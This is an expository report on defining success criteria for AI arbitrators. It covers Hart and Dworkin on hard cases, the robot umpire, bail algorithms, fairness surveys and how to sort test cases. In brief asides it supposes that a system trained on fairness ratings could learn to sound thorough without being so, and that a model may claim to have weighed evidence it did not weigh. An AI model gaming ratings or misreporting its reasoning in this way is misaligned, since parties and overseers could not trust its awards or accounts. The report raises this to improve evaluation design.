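# Specifying success criteria for AI adjudicators and arbitrators

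## How judging a dispute differs from playing a game or recognising an image

An AI adjudicator is an AI system that decides a dispute between parties, or drafts the decision for a human to approve. Its builders have to define what counts as a good decision, first to train the system and then to test whether it is fit for use. This definition is the hard part of building an adjudicator, whereas it was the easy part of teaching computers to play board games or recognise what is in a photograph. Most of the difficulty would remain however capable the underlying technology became.

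### Adjudicators, mediators and predictors

An adjudicator settles a dispute by deciding it. Judges get that power from the state. Arbitrators get it from the parties, who agree, usually in a contract made before any dispute arises, to accept a private person's decision, called an award. A mediator can only help the parties reach their own settlement, and if they refuse to settle, the dispute remains unresolved. An outcome predictor only estimates what a court or arbitrator will decide, and a lawyer might consult it before advising a client to sue. The success criteria in this report are for adjudicators, including arbitrators.

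Systems that predict court decisions can look like adjudicators, because both take in a case file and name a winner. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, report a review of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions, of which only 12 did. Many of the others used the text of the final judgment as input, including the verdict, so they tested whether a system could find the verdict in the text. Even a system that does predict decisions has a different task from an adjudicator, because a good predictor forecasts the court's result even when it is wrong, while a good adjudicator would not reach that result.

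The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) already offer an AI arbitrator for two-party construction cases that can be decided on documents alone. They trained it on their own past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. Human arbitrators oversee each outcome, revise it if needed, and issue the award. AAA-ICDR projects that a typical low-value case will take 30 to 45 days this way instead of 60 to 75, according to *International Arbitration*, a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump.

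A human arbitrator's signature settles who is responsible for an award, but an AI that drafts the award still needs a success criterion because its draft already names a winner. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) divides legal work into tasks, such as research and document review, and judgments, such as determining who is liable. It classes drafting judicial opinions as a task and lists over-reliance as the risk for judges. A drafted award fits both categories, because it is a document to edit and also contains a conclusion that a busy arbitrator may let stand.

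An AI arbitrator might have to decide a dispute like the following. A contractor's written contract requires a written change order (a signed document altering the agreed work and price) before the owner has to pay for extra work. Partway through the job, the owner's site manager orally approves some extra work. The contractor does it and claims $60,000, but the owner cites the clause and refuses to pay.

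If a signed change order covered the work and the price, nearly all competent adjudicators would find for the contractor, so this variant is a *settled case*. The version with only the oral approval is a *contested case*, one on which competent adjudicators disagree after hearing the same facts and arguments.

### What a learning system needs from its target

A learning system produces an output, some procedure scores it, and the training process adjusts the system to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle often repeats millions of times. Because the score determines what counts as better, designers want to score outputs against *ground truth*, an answer fixed independently of the system under test. They want it for a great many cases and at low cost.

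The board game Go meets these demands about as well as any task can. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and when play ends the rules fix how to count the position. A short program can do the counting without relying on anyone's opinion. It can also count games that no human has ever played, so a system can play against itself as many times as its designers can afford and receive a correct result every time. Human skill doesn't limit the target either, because a move that every expert dislikes still counts as part of a win if it leads to one.

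No such rule defines what a dog looks like in a photograph, so researchers have people label the pictures. The labels work as a target because people nearly always give the same one. They will differ over a blurred shape, but a designer can drop those pictures or take a majority vote, and lose little. The label is also usually right or wrong as a matter of fact. The same is true of finding tumours on X-rays, which Koenecke and colleagues mention as a common medical use of computer vision with no direct counterpart in law. A radiologist may misread the film, but a biopsy can show the mistake later.

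### What a dispute lacks

In the change-order case, nobody recorded the conversation on the site. The contractor may remember the words "go ahead", the manager may remember promising to ask the owner, and both may be honest. Someone labelling a photograph can look at the photograph itself, but an arbitrator has to decide one way or the other on this evidence, and even a perfectly careful finding can still be false.

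Even if everyone agreed on what the manager said, they would still have to decide what the clause means for a case like this one, which is difficult because of language itself. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule forbidding vehicles in the park plainly covers a motor car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of rules their *open texture*. General words have familiar instances on which everyone agrees, but other cases share only some features of those instances. Whoever applies the rule to these other cases has to make something like a choice. Canons of interpretation give only limited help, because they are themselves general rules stated in general words.

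On Hart's account, longer drafting would not fix this, for two reasons. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so their aims are also incomplete. The people who banned vehicles had decided that quiet mattered more than motorists' convenience, but not whether it mattered more than the pleasure of children with toy cars, because that question had not come up. Similarly, the people who wrote a change-order clause had presumably decided that a contractor should not surprise the owner with a bill, but they may never have considered what should follow when the owner's own manager asks for the work.

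People do not reliably agree on what even a short, everyday instruction means. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, recounts a hypothetical from a 2023 opinion by US Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett. A parent hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the kids have fun, and the babysitter takes the kids to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. Barrett thought that, as a matter of common sense, the instruction did not cover the trip. In a later survey of non-lawyers, only 8% thought the babysitter had broken the rule. If the expert and the annotators on an image-labelling project disagreed this much, the project would have to stop and re-examine what its labels meant.

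Some legal standards, such as Hart's example of "reasonable care", openly call for a value judgment. A court applying this standard wants people to take precautions that avert substantial harm without sacrificing too much else that matters. How much is too much depends on the case, and people often learn the answer only afterwards, from the court. If the contractor's claim depends on whether he *reasonably* relied on the manager's word, the arbitrator must weigh an owner's interest in controlling costs against a builder's interest in being paid for work the owner's side requested, however much evidence she has about the conversation.

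Nothing that happens later will show whether the adjudicator weighed the case correctly. In a dispute over a building, for example, the building stands whichever party pays. An appeal, where one is available, is useful, but it only produces another decision by other people on much the same materials. Bail hearings are a partial exception, since a released defendant either returns to court or does not. Koenecke and colleagues make a related point about legal services in general, which is that even the most appropriate solution does not guarantee a good result, so the quality of the service is hard to evaluate even afterwards. Philosophers disagree about whether contested cases have right answers that nobody can verify, but a designer would have trouble finding ground truth either way.

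### The robot umpire

Calling balls and strikes in baseball is a case in between. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire behind home plate calls it a strike if the ball passed through the strike zone, an imaginary region over the plate, and a ball otherwise. This is a kind of adjudication, because an official applies a rule to a fact that two interested parties dispute. A machine can now do it too, by tracking the flight of the ball.

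Human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong, according to a figure Hasday cites, and he reports no dispute that the machine is more accurate. The commissioner of Major League Baseball had said it was, and writers who wanted to keep the machine out of the game conceded the point and objected on other grounds. The league was already using the tracking data to grade its umpires, which amounts to treating the machine as ground truth. Hasday calls this the *consensus path* to showing that an artificial judge is better than a human one, in which all the relevant stakeholders accept that it is.

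He then asks what made the consensus possible, and sorts both pitches and lawsuits by whether judges who had reviewed all the evidence would agree. Where they would, the pitch or case is *determinate*. Where they would not, the cause may be an unclear rule, unclear facts or both. Out of every 100, let A be the number of determinate cases and B the number of all the rest. Let C be the share of determinate cases that human judges get wrong and D the share that the machine gets wrong. A consensus can form, Hasday argues, if

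A × (C − D) > B.

The left side is the number of plain mistakes the machine would avoid. The right side is the harm it could do if it judged every indeterminate case worse than the human would. Hasday grants that this assumption overstates the danger. In his illustration, 95 pitches in 100 are determinate, and humans misjudge 8% of those while the machine misjudges none. The machine therefore avoids 7.6 mistakes and does worse than the human on at most 5 pitches.

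The condition is very demanding: with the same error rates, it fails if fewer than 93 cases in 100 are determinate. If only half are, it cannot hold even if human judges decide every determinate case wrongly and the machine decides every one correctly. It may be hard to meet in baseball too, because the 8% in the illustration matches the umpires' error rate on all pitches, including close ones, and they presumably miss fewer of the obvious ones. If they missed 3% of those, at least 98 pitches in 100 would have to be determinate. The formula explains why agreement came easily in one setting and has not come in another, but it does not measure anyone's accuracy.

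Baseball nearly meets the condition because somebody must call every pitch the batter lets go, and most pitches are nowhere near the edge of the zone. Human eyesight is also poorly suited to the task, since a fastball reaches the plate in about 450 milliseconds and is over it for about 10. Lawsuits differ in both respects. People mostly litigate when the outcome is in doubt, so the cases that reach a judge are mostly uncertain ones. Hasday suggests that asylum claims, foreclosures and patent applications may be closer to baseball, since lawyers do not choose among them. But judges also differ in philosophy more than umpires do, and most of the facts they must find were never recorded and reach them through human memory.

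Major League Baseball adopted the machine in 2026, after Hasday wrote, but a human umpire still makes each call, and the machine reviews it only if a batter, pitcher or catcher challenges it. Players made 10,557 challenges in the first regular season, and the machine overturned 5,686 calls, or 54%, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Because players challenge the calls they believe are wrong, this rate doesn't estimate how often umpires err across all pitches. Contracts that lead to lawsuits are similarly unrepresentative of contracts in general.

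Even with the machine in place, someone had to decide what counts as a strike. The rulebook describes a three-dimensional zone from just below the batter's kneecap to the midpoint between his shoulders and the top of his trousers, and a pitch is a strike if any part of the ball passes through any part of that zone. A pitch that only clips the bottom of the zone at the front, or the top at the back, is therefore a strike under the rules, but umpires usually call it a ball, as players and fans expect. When the top minor league tried the machine, baseball's officials changed the electronic zone from three dimensions to two so that its calls would better fit those expectations, although this departed from the written rule.

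The major-league version is similar. Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, on the league's statistics site, gives the zone as 17 inches wide, from 27% to 53.5% of the player's measured height, with the ball's position taken as it crosses the middle of the plate. The league chose those numbers as a matter of policy. The machine can measure very precisely whether a pitch met them, but camera data could not have settled whether to use them instead of the rulebook's zone or the one umpires habitually called. An arbitration institution would likewise have to choose between the change-order clause as written and the way people in the building trade actually behave before it could start measuring accuracy.

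Passan (2026), in *MLB 2026*, reviewed the first 47 games and noted that the machine's margin of error, about a sixth of an inch according to the league, is larger than some of the errors it corrects. About a dozen of the first 175 challenges concerned pitches inside that margin, and the machine's rulings on them still counted.

### Final decisions and correct ones

Sport and law both need decisions that end the argument, but a final decision can still be wrong. Otherwise, nobody could assess an adjudicator's accuracy. Hart illustrated this with a game. Suppose that players have been keeping their own score by applying a scoring rule, and then appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. The score is now what the scorer says it is, in the sense that the players' own tallies no longer affect the result. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer's duty is to apply it. If he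 is careless or drunk and records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though the ruling is a mistake.

Hart contrasts this with a different game, "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is whatever the scorer chooses. It would make no sense to ask whether the scorer had scored correctly, and a player who announced the score could only be guessing at the scorer's ruling. Ordinary games differ because their rules have a core of settled meaning. Scorers and judges both have to make choices where the rules don't settle the answer, and Hart accepts that judges have a far more important creative power than scorers, but he denies that this turns the whole activity into scorer's discretion. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998), a conference paper on argumentation, restates the distinction in terms of what a verdict does. A judge who pronounces someone guilty gives that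 person the institutional status of being guilty, and also makes an assertion that may be false. The pronouncement holds until someone overturns it, even if the assertion is false.

In the variant with the signed change order, if nothing else is in dispute, an arbitrator who rejected the contractor's claim would issue a binding but wrong award. That gives a designer at least something to test against. In the variant with only the manager's oral approval, the core of the rule does not settle who should win. An arbitrator can still make mistakes in that case, such as overlooking the clause or relying on testimony that nobody gave, but a scorer cannot detect them just by looking at which party won.

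Hart's argument also helps distinguish adjudicators from predictors. A lawyer who tells the contractor what his rights are may be forecasting what the tribunal will do, and where the rule is unclear, a guarded forecast is often the best she can offer. The tribunal cannot decide the case by forecasting its own ruling. Even in plain cases, forecasts depend on judges treating rules as standards. Hart compares these forecasts to the prediction that chess players will move the bishop diagonally, which comes true because the players accept the rule.

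### The tasks that are hardest to evaluate

Kapoor and colleagues (2024) ranked legal uses of AI by how easily they can be evaluated, based on whether the task has a clear correct answer and whether the system can see all the information that matters. Sorting requests for legal help by area of law does well on both, since lawyers can label the requests and mostly agree. A tool at the US Social Security Administration that checks draft benefits decisions for specific defects, such as a failure to address an applicant's medical claim, also does well because the claim and the draft contain everything it needs. Preparing a legal filing does badly because reasonable lawyers would write it differently. The paper places automated dispute resolution in the same group.

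They also observed that the tasks hardest to evaluate tend to be the ones that would change the legal profession most, and so are the most prone to inflated claims. The models of 2024 are out of date, but the observation was about the tasks, and better models have not supplied the correct answers needed to evaluate them. A clerk can check in a minute whether a system has correctly classified the contractor's claim as construction law. But there is no label for checking whether the system was right to make the owner pay $60,000 based on a conversation, because that is the question the parties went to arbitration to settle.

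## Deciding what the decisions are meant to achieve

An arbitration institution that wants to score draft awards first has to say what awards are for. People want several things from an adjudicator, and a system can do well on one while doing badly on another.

The most obvious aim is a correct outcome, where the contractor gets the $60,000 if he is entitled to it and not otherwise. Another is fair procedure, which usually means that both sides can present their case, and answer the other side's, before a neutral decision-maker. Treating like cases alike is a separate aim, because an arbitrator could handle two identical change-order claims with equal care and still decide them differently. Institutions also want the losing party to accept the result, since an owner who thinks the process was rigged may refuse to pay. Two further aims are low cost, because a hearing with witnesses could cost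 a good part of the $60,000, and finality, which lets both firms close their books on the project.

Some of these aims may matter only because they serve others. A hearing helps an arbitrator get the facts right, so one could value it purely for accuracy. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes a different view from the legal theorist Lon Fuller, who defined adjudication by the chance it gives the affected party to present proofs and reasoned arguments. He held that whatever destroys the meaning of that participation destroys adjudication too. Human courts can mostly leave this disagreement unresolved, because their hearings serve both purposes. The designer of an AI adjudicator may have to resolve it, because a system could turn out to be just as accurate without hearing from the parties. Hearings would then be worth keeping only if they mattered for some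 reason other than accuracy, as Fuller believed.

### When an outcome can be judged apart from its procedure

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls sorted procedures by whether the right outcome can be defined independently of the procedure and, if so, whether the procedure is sure to produce it.

In *perfect procedural justice*, there is an independent standard for a fair outcome and a procedure that is sure to meet it. If equal shares of a cake are fair, let one person cut it and take the last piece, and she will cut equally. A criminal trial is an example of *imperfect procedural justice*. It has an independent standard, since the court should convict the defendant only if he committed the offence, but even a court that follows every rule will sometimes convict an innocent person. In *pure procedural justice*, there is no independent standard. If people freely place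 fair bets, the final distribution of money is fair because it resulted from those bets. Rawls added that the procedure makes the result fair only if people actually carry it out, so a person doesn't owe money just because he might have lost a fair game that nobody played.

The claim with a signed change order falls under imperfect procedural justice, because the contract supplies the answer. The claim based on oral approval does not fall under pure procedural justice, so assessing only the procedure is not enough. A coin toss is neutral and very cheap, but nobody would accept it as a way of deciding what a contract requires.

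Rawls's idea of *quasi-pure* procedural justice, which he applied to legislation, fits better. Principles of justice rule out some laws, and any remaining law is just if the legislature enacted it properly. Similarly, the clause and the evidence rule out some awards, such as $90,000 on a $60,000 claim. Among the remaining awards, a tester can examine how the system decided but has no independent basis for marking the outcome wrong. The condition that someone must actually carry out the procedure also matters, because a language model can write that it weighed both sides' evidence whether or not it did.

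### Courts and arbitration

Courts serve the public as well as the parties, because other people learn what the law is from their rulings. An arbitrator works for the parties, who can largely choose the aims of the arbitration themselves. They can give up a hearing, set a deadline, or in many countries authorise the arbitrator to decide by what seems fair instead of by strict law. The same AI system might therefore need different success criteria under different contracts.

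Courts and arbitration also treat mistakes differently. A party who loses in court can usually appeal because the judge got the law wrong. The Federal Arbitration Act, the 1925 statute under which US courts enforce arbitration agreements, lets a judge set aside an award for reasons such as corruption, evident partiality or an arbitrator exceeding her powers, but generally not for an ordinary mistake about the contract. The parties gain finality but lose some accuracy, and an institution has to catch errors before it issues the award.

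Horton (2024), in *Forced Robot Arbitration*, argues that most objections to AI judges do not apply to AI arbitrators. His main example is opacity. A court that used a machine unable to explain its conclusions might violate due process, because explanations help justify the state's power over the parties. Arbitration, however, is already private and often confidential, and many awards come without reasons. Horton also expects companies to want AI arbitrators because they are cheap. Since 2019, plaintiffs' lawyers have been filing mass arbitrations, thousands of individual claims at once, which can leave a company owing millions of dollars in arbitrators' fees.

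This is a good argument that AI arbitration is likely to spread, but it is a poor guide to success criteria. It shows what arbitration already tolerates, and an institution that wants good awards has no reason to aim for the least that the law will enforce. (The duty to give reasons is a case in point, since parties can demand reasons even where the law does not.)

Consent is weaker in forced arbitration, where a company puts an arbitration clause in a standard contract that consumers or employees cannot negotiate. Horton cites one study that found such clauses in the consumer contracts of 81% of Fortune 100 firms, and another that estimated they covered 60 million non-union workers. Critics suspect that arbitrators favour the company, which typically pays their fees and can bring them more work. The same concern applies to AI arbitrators, because the vendor wants repeat business and the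 company that drafts the clause can also choose the system.

Horton argues that when the Federal Arbitration Act was passed in 1925, "arbitration" meant a process conducted by a person. On his reading, federal law therefore does not require courts to enforce agreements to let an AI decide, and each state can set its own policy. That argument presumably would not apply to a system like AAA-ICDR's, in which a human arbitrator issues the award.

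### A three-step comparison, tried on bail

Suppose an institution chooses correct outcomes as its main aim. Hasday's *comparison path* sets out what it would then take to show that a machine is better than a human judge when people do not already agree that it is. The path requires a consensus on the legal objective of the proceeding, a metric for how well a judge achieves that objective, and an empirical demonstration that the machine does better on the metric.

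This argument has gone furthest in bail decisions. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. Proponents say everyone agrees that the objective is to limit flight and danger while jailing as few people as possible. They measure how often released defendants miss court or are arrested again, at a given release rate.

The best-known demonstration is Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained an algorithm on past New York City cases to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court if released, which was the risk that New York law told judges to consider. They then simulated a policy of jailing the defendants with the highest predicted risk. At the judges' own jailing rate, the policy reduced failures to appear by 14.4% to 24.7%. Alternatively, it reduced jailing by 18.5%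 to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear. The paper's headline figures refer to these failures as "crime".

The calculation was difficult because the data came from the judges' own decisions. A jailed defendant cannot skip court, so nobody knows whether he would have if released. Assuming that he would have behaved like released defendants with similar files could make the algorithm look better than it is. The judge may have jailed him because of something not in the file, such as how he acted in the courtroom, in which case the released defendants were safer than he was.

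Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by using differences between judges. Cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail until its jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. They could then compare the results with those of the stricter judges without guessing. This method tests only the choice of additional defendants to jail, not what would happen if the algorithm released someone whom every judge would have jailed. For that, the researchers had to make assumptions. The lower figure in each range comes from the worst case, in which every defendant released by the algorithm but jailed by the judges would have failed to appear.

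The same gap in the data affects other aims. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) describes it as a fundamental obstacle to finding out whether a bail algorithm discriminates, and develops statistical methods to overcome it.

Hasday reports that critics have attacked all three steps. Some reject the supposed consensus because they consider ending racial disparities just as important. For example, a critic at the American Civil Liberties Union's New Jersey branch said that the state's algorithm had greatly reduced the jail population without making the public less safe, but objected that it had not dealt with racial bias in who stayed in jail.

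Other critics accept the objective but object to how it is measured. The data do not distinguish someone who missed a hearing because of a sick child from someone who fled the state. Arrests also depend on where police look, so two people who behave identically can have different chances of rearrest. These critics would prefer to measure intentional evasion and harm to others, but the available data record neither.

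The attack on the third step came mainly from a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, which found that a widely used commercial tool predicted reoffending no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat humans in the three other datasets they examined. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each prediction whether they had been right, which is closer to the situation of judges, who rarely get such prompt feedback.

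More recent evidence also favours the algorithms. In many places a judge sees an algorithm's recommendation and can override it, which would be useful if judges noticed things that the algorithm missed. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This considerably strengthens the third step, but it does not support the first two, because a judge who overrides the algorithm to serve another aim will look inaccurate on a metric that omits that aim.

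Bail is also an unusually favourable case. Tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, fails at the first step because lawyers disagree about whether it exists mainly to compensate victims, deter harm or serve other purposes. Sentencing fails at the same step for similar reasons. Contract law arguably passes it, since there is wide agreement that a court should look for what the parties intended when they made the contract. But Hasday thinks contract law fails at the second step because no conceivable metric could measure whether a judge has found that intention.

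### How fair people find AI judges

Acceptance is easier to measure than correctness, because researchers can ask people what they think. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia did this in two experiments with US participants. In the first, 1,710 people each read a story in which a man failed to get a refund for a $2,500 camera in a consumer arbitration, was denied bail, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers also varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow how the decision was made. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

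The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human on average. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points, and an understandable decision raised them by about the same amount. In the second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points and the gains were 0.29 and 0.30. On these averages, an algorithm that offers both a hearing and an understandable decision would be rated about as fair as a human who offers neither.

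Participants believed that the algorithm was less accurate and less thorough. In an exploratory analysis, these beliefs explained more of the gap than any feeling that a machine could not understand John or give him a voice. Participants had read that both kinds of decision-maker were highly accurate, so simply announcing a good test result may not change many minds.

When a human decided, readers' ratings of the procedure averaged 3.6 for the consumer arbitration, against 4.6 for bail and 5.0 for sentencing. These differences are larger than the one between human and machine. The arbitration may have scored lower because John had sent the retailer photographs of the problem and readers thought he deserved his refund. If so, some of them were rating the outcome when asked about the procedure.

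Adding a human seems to remove the fairness gap almost regardless of what the human does. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two further experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated decisions by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human reviewing an algorithm's recommendation. Human review eliminated the gap overall, even when the review was minimal, but only narrowed it among Black liberals. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) also found that people viewed hybrid decisions much as they viewed human ones. Chen and colleagues warn of *human-washing*, in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

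Human-washing is a good reason not to use perceived fairness as the only criterion. An institution that cared only about ratings could have an arbitrator glance at each draft and sign it, and the ratings would hardly change if the drafts got worse. A system trained to raise ratings might learn to sound patient and thorough without becoming either. Participants in these experiments were also reading about a stranger's case, and an owner who has just lost $60,000 may judge the process differently. Ratings are still useful as one criterion, since low ones can reveal a defect, such as decisions that leave parties unable to tell what evidence the system used.

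### Aims that conflict

Organisations that publish principles for AI tend to list aims like these without ranking them. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) give the example of a court choosing between three bail tools. Tool A is fairly accurate but more often overstates the risk posed by Black and male defendants. Tool B has the same error rate for every group but makes slightly more errors overall. Tool C is as accurate as A and as even-handed as B but uses more sensitive personal data. They looked at several government frameworks and found none that would settle which tool the court should choose. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires privacy, accuracy, consistency and protection against bias, but on their reading sets no priorities among them. A regulator can therefore criticise whichever tool the court chooses.

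Developers face trade-offs of this kind only after making the easy improvements. Bambauer and Zarsky give the example of a medical algorithm that used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Because Black patients had often gone without treatment, the algorithm underestimated their needs, and its designers could probably have fixed this without making anything else worse. Once such fixes are made, Bambauer and Zarsky argue, developers should make trade-offs as deliberately as they can. Where the law sets no priority, they argue that a system built on well-considered trade-offs should count as "fair enough".

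That is a reasonable standard for judging a developer's conduct, but it does not determine which trade-off to make, and a party who loses because of a careful choice may still have a good complaint about it. There is a traditional ranking for accuracy and cost. Hasday writes that US civil procedure has almost always put accuracy first, giving it up only where a slight gain would cost too much. He notes that writers on robot judges have tended to ask instead whether the machine is accurate enough that a human is no longer worth paying for. An institution has to decide which approach to take before it sets a pass mark.

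Writing a ranking down also exposes preferences that human judges can act on without saying so. Judges often give the benefit of the doubt to lawyers known for honesty, and some are more lenient with people who have no lawyer. Hasday points out that designers could program a machine to do the same, but that a court system would be very unlikely to agree to it openly. An institution that is unwilling to write a preference into a system's objective should probably not let the system learn it from past awards either.

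### An objective for the change-order dispute

For claims like the contractor's, an institution could write:

> The system drafts awards on payment claims under written construction contracts, for an arbitrator to review. It relies only on material that both parties have seen and had a chance to answer. It reaches the result the contract and the governing law require, on the facts that material best supports. Where competent arbitrators could defend more than one result, it decides the claim as it would any other with the same relevant facts. It seeks further evidence only if the cost is proportionate to the sum in dispute and to the chance of changing the result.

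Fair procedure always takes priority here. If the system found a photograph online that seemed to prove the manager approved the work, it would have to show the photograph to both parties before using it, even if that delayed the award.

Greater accuracy justifies extra cost only up to a point. If the claim turns on whether the manager said "go ahead", the documents may not settle it, and the system should pass the case to an arbitrator who can question both men. A $5,000 hearing is worth holding if it might well reverse a $60,000 award, but a $40,000 forensic search of old phones probably isn't worth the money. If the governing law makes oral approval irrelevant, the arbitrator doesn't need the hearing.

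In settled cases, correctness takes priority over consistency. If earlier awards overlooked a statute that overrides the clause, the system should not repeat the mistake to stay consistent. In contested cases, consistency takes priority. This rules out Hasday's suggestion that if people agree a certain call should go one way only some of the time, designers could program the machine to make it that way in, say, 60% of cases. That may be tolerable for pitches at the corner of the strike zone, but two contractors with identical claims would have good reason to object if one won and the other lost by chance.

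The objective does not include the parties' acceptance of the decision. The institution can survey the parties and investigate when ratings fall, but it should not change who wins to please them. The objective also excludes finality, because that comes from the arbitration agreement and takes effect once the arbitrator signs. Finality makes her review of the draft more important, since a court is unlikely to correct an error she misses.

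Other parties might reasonably rank these aims differently. Two firms that trade every week may prefer a rough answer by Friday to a better one next month, and they can say so in their contract. The same term in a consumer contract would be harder to defend, because the company would have chosen speed over accuracy for both sides.

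## Separating cases that have a right answer from cases that do not

The objective for the change-order dispute puts correctness first in settled cases and consistency first in contested ones. Before an institution can test a system against this objective, someone has to sort the test cases into those two groups. Legal philosophers have long argued about whether contested cases have right answers, and the debate affects what a tester can conclude when experts disagree.

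### Hart and Dworkin on hard cases

*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) uses a rule against vehicles in the park to distinguish clear cases, the "core of settled meaning", from doubtful ones, the "penumbra". Deduction can't settle a doubtful case such as a toy car, because it would need a premise stating whether a toy car is a vehicle, which is the point in doubt. On this view the rules don't determine the answer, and the judge has to use discretion. Hart did not think this made the decision arbitrary, since an argument can be sound without being logically conclusive.

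Ronald Dworkin denied that judges have this kind of discretion. He argued that a legal system contains principles as well as rules, and that principles still apply when the rules give no clear answer. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889. A young man had murdered his grandfather, who had left him property in a will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the property on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. In Dworkin's view, this principle was already part of the law, and the judges had a duty to give it weight.

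Shapiro, in *Hart-Dworkin Debate*, notes that Dworkin's 1986 critique differs dramatically from his 1967 one. In the later version, the law is whatever follows from the best interpretation of the legal materials, and finding that interpretation takes moral judgment. But Dworkin continued to hold that one side in a hard case is entitled to win. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that, under Dworkin's account, a judge has a duty to work out which party has the stronger legal argument, even in a hard case.

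One argument for Dworkin is that if the arbitrator makes new law when she orders the owner to pay $60,000, she unfairly holds him to an obligation he did not have when his manager approved the work. Another is that lawyers argue as if there is a right answer, as the contractor's and owner's lawyers do even though they disagree about who should win. *Dworkin, Hart, and the Problem of Theoretical Perspective* observes that Dworkin may disagree with these participants about what the answer is, but Hart seems to disagree with all of them about whether there is one.

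Neither argument is decisive. Making law after the event is unfair, which is a reason to wish that an answer already existed but only weak evidence that one did. Advocates would probably argue as if there were a right answer even if there were none, since a lawyer who told the tribunal that the law did not settle the question would be conceding much of her client's case.

Lawyers normally assume that a contract is either valid or not valid, and that a defendant is either liable or not liable. Dworkin's *No right answer* distinguishes two kinds of sceptic who deny that such questions always have a right answer. One thinks that lawyers' language leaves out a third possibility, much as "young or old" leaves out the middle-aged. The other accepts that there is no third category but denies that one of the two descriptions is always true, perhaps because the concept is vague. Whichever sceptic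 is right, the arbitrator must still either order the owner to pay or not.

On Hart's view, cases in the penumbra have no right answer, so a tester can't write an answer key for them. Dworkin's view doesn't supply a key either. To explain how a right answer could exist, he imagined an ideal judge, Hercules. According to an article in the Australian legal journal Hearsay, Hercules would always reach the right answer, but ordinary judges lack his time and talents. Ordinary judges and lawyers would have to write the answer key, and they disagree in contested cases.

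The two views do differ on what a vote among experts means. Suppose 60% of arbitrators would find for the owner. If Dworkin is right, and arbitrators get hard cases right somewhat more often than not, the vote is weak evidence that the owner should win. If Hart is right, the vote only shows how arbitrators tend to use their discretion. A tester who doesn't want to take sides can record the vote without treating the majority's answer as correct.

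### Why the wording of a rule is not enough

A case may not be settled just because the rule's words plainly cover it. Lon Fuller imagined residents who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, in the park as a war memorial. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that the truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but that Fuller thought it far from plain that the rule ought to exclude it. In his view, nobody could know whether the rule covered the truck without considering the rule's purpose. Fuller had little quarrel with Hart about the penumbra, but he rejected the idea that language alone fixes the core.

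Construction contracts can raise the same problem. Suppose a contract bars payment for extra work done before a change order is signed. A retaining wall starts to give way at midnight, the contractor props it up, and nobody signs a change order until morning. The clause as written bars payment, but many arbitrators would hesitate to apply it, because it exists to stop contractors from surprising owners with avoidable bills. Software that searched the contract for a signature requirement and the file for a signature would mark this case as having a right answer. The institution has to ask adjudicators whether it does.

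Knowing why a case is unclear also helps. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes ambiguity, when there is too little information to pick out one interpretation, from vagueness, when it is unclear where to draw the line. If arbitrators disagree because the file doesn't say whether the site manager had authority to approve extra work, the institution may be able to fix the test case by adding the missing document. Another document may not help if they disagree about whether the contractor's reliance on the manager was *reasonable*.

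### Giving several adjudicators the same file

The most direct way to sort cases is to have several adjudicators decide the same file independently. They should not discuss it first, because a respected colleague's opinion could make a contested case look settled.

Three adjudicators are too few to show whether a case is settled. If a case would split the profession 60 to 40, three randomly chosen adjudicators will all agree 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), making the case look settled when it isn't. With ten adjudicators, the chance of unanimity falls below 1%, but unanimity becomes too strict a test. Even if 95% of the profession would decide a case the same way, at least one of the ten will dissent 40% of the time.

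A more workable rule is to call a case settled if at least nine of the ten agree. This would correctly classify about 91% of the cases on which the profession splits 95 to 5, and misclassify about 5% of those on which it splits 60 to 40. A test set of 100 cases would require 1,000 decisions.

Some dissenters will have made a mistake, such as missing the clause on page 40. A case is contested only if adjudicators disagree after considering the same facts and arguments, so the institution should circulate everyone's reasons without names and let each person vote again. If a dissenter changes her vote because she had missed the clause, the case was probably settled all along. If she still disagrees after reading the other side's reasons, the case is contested.

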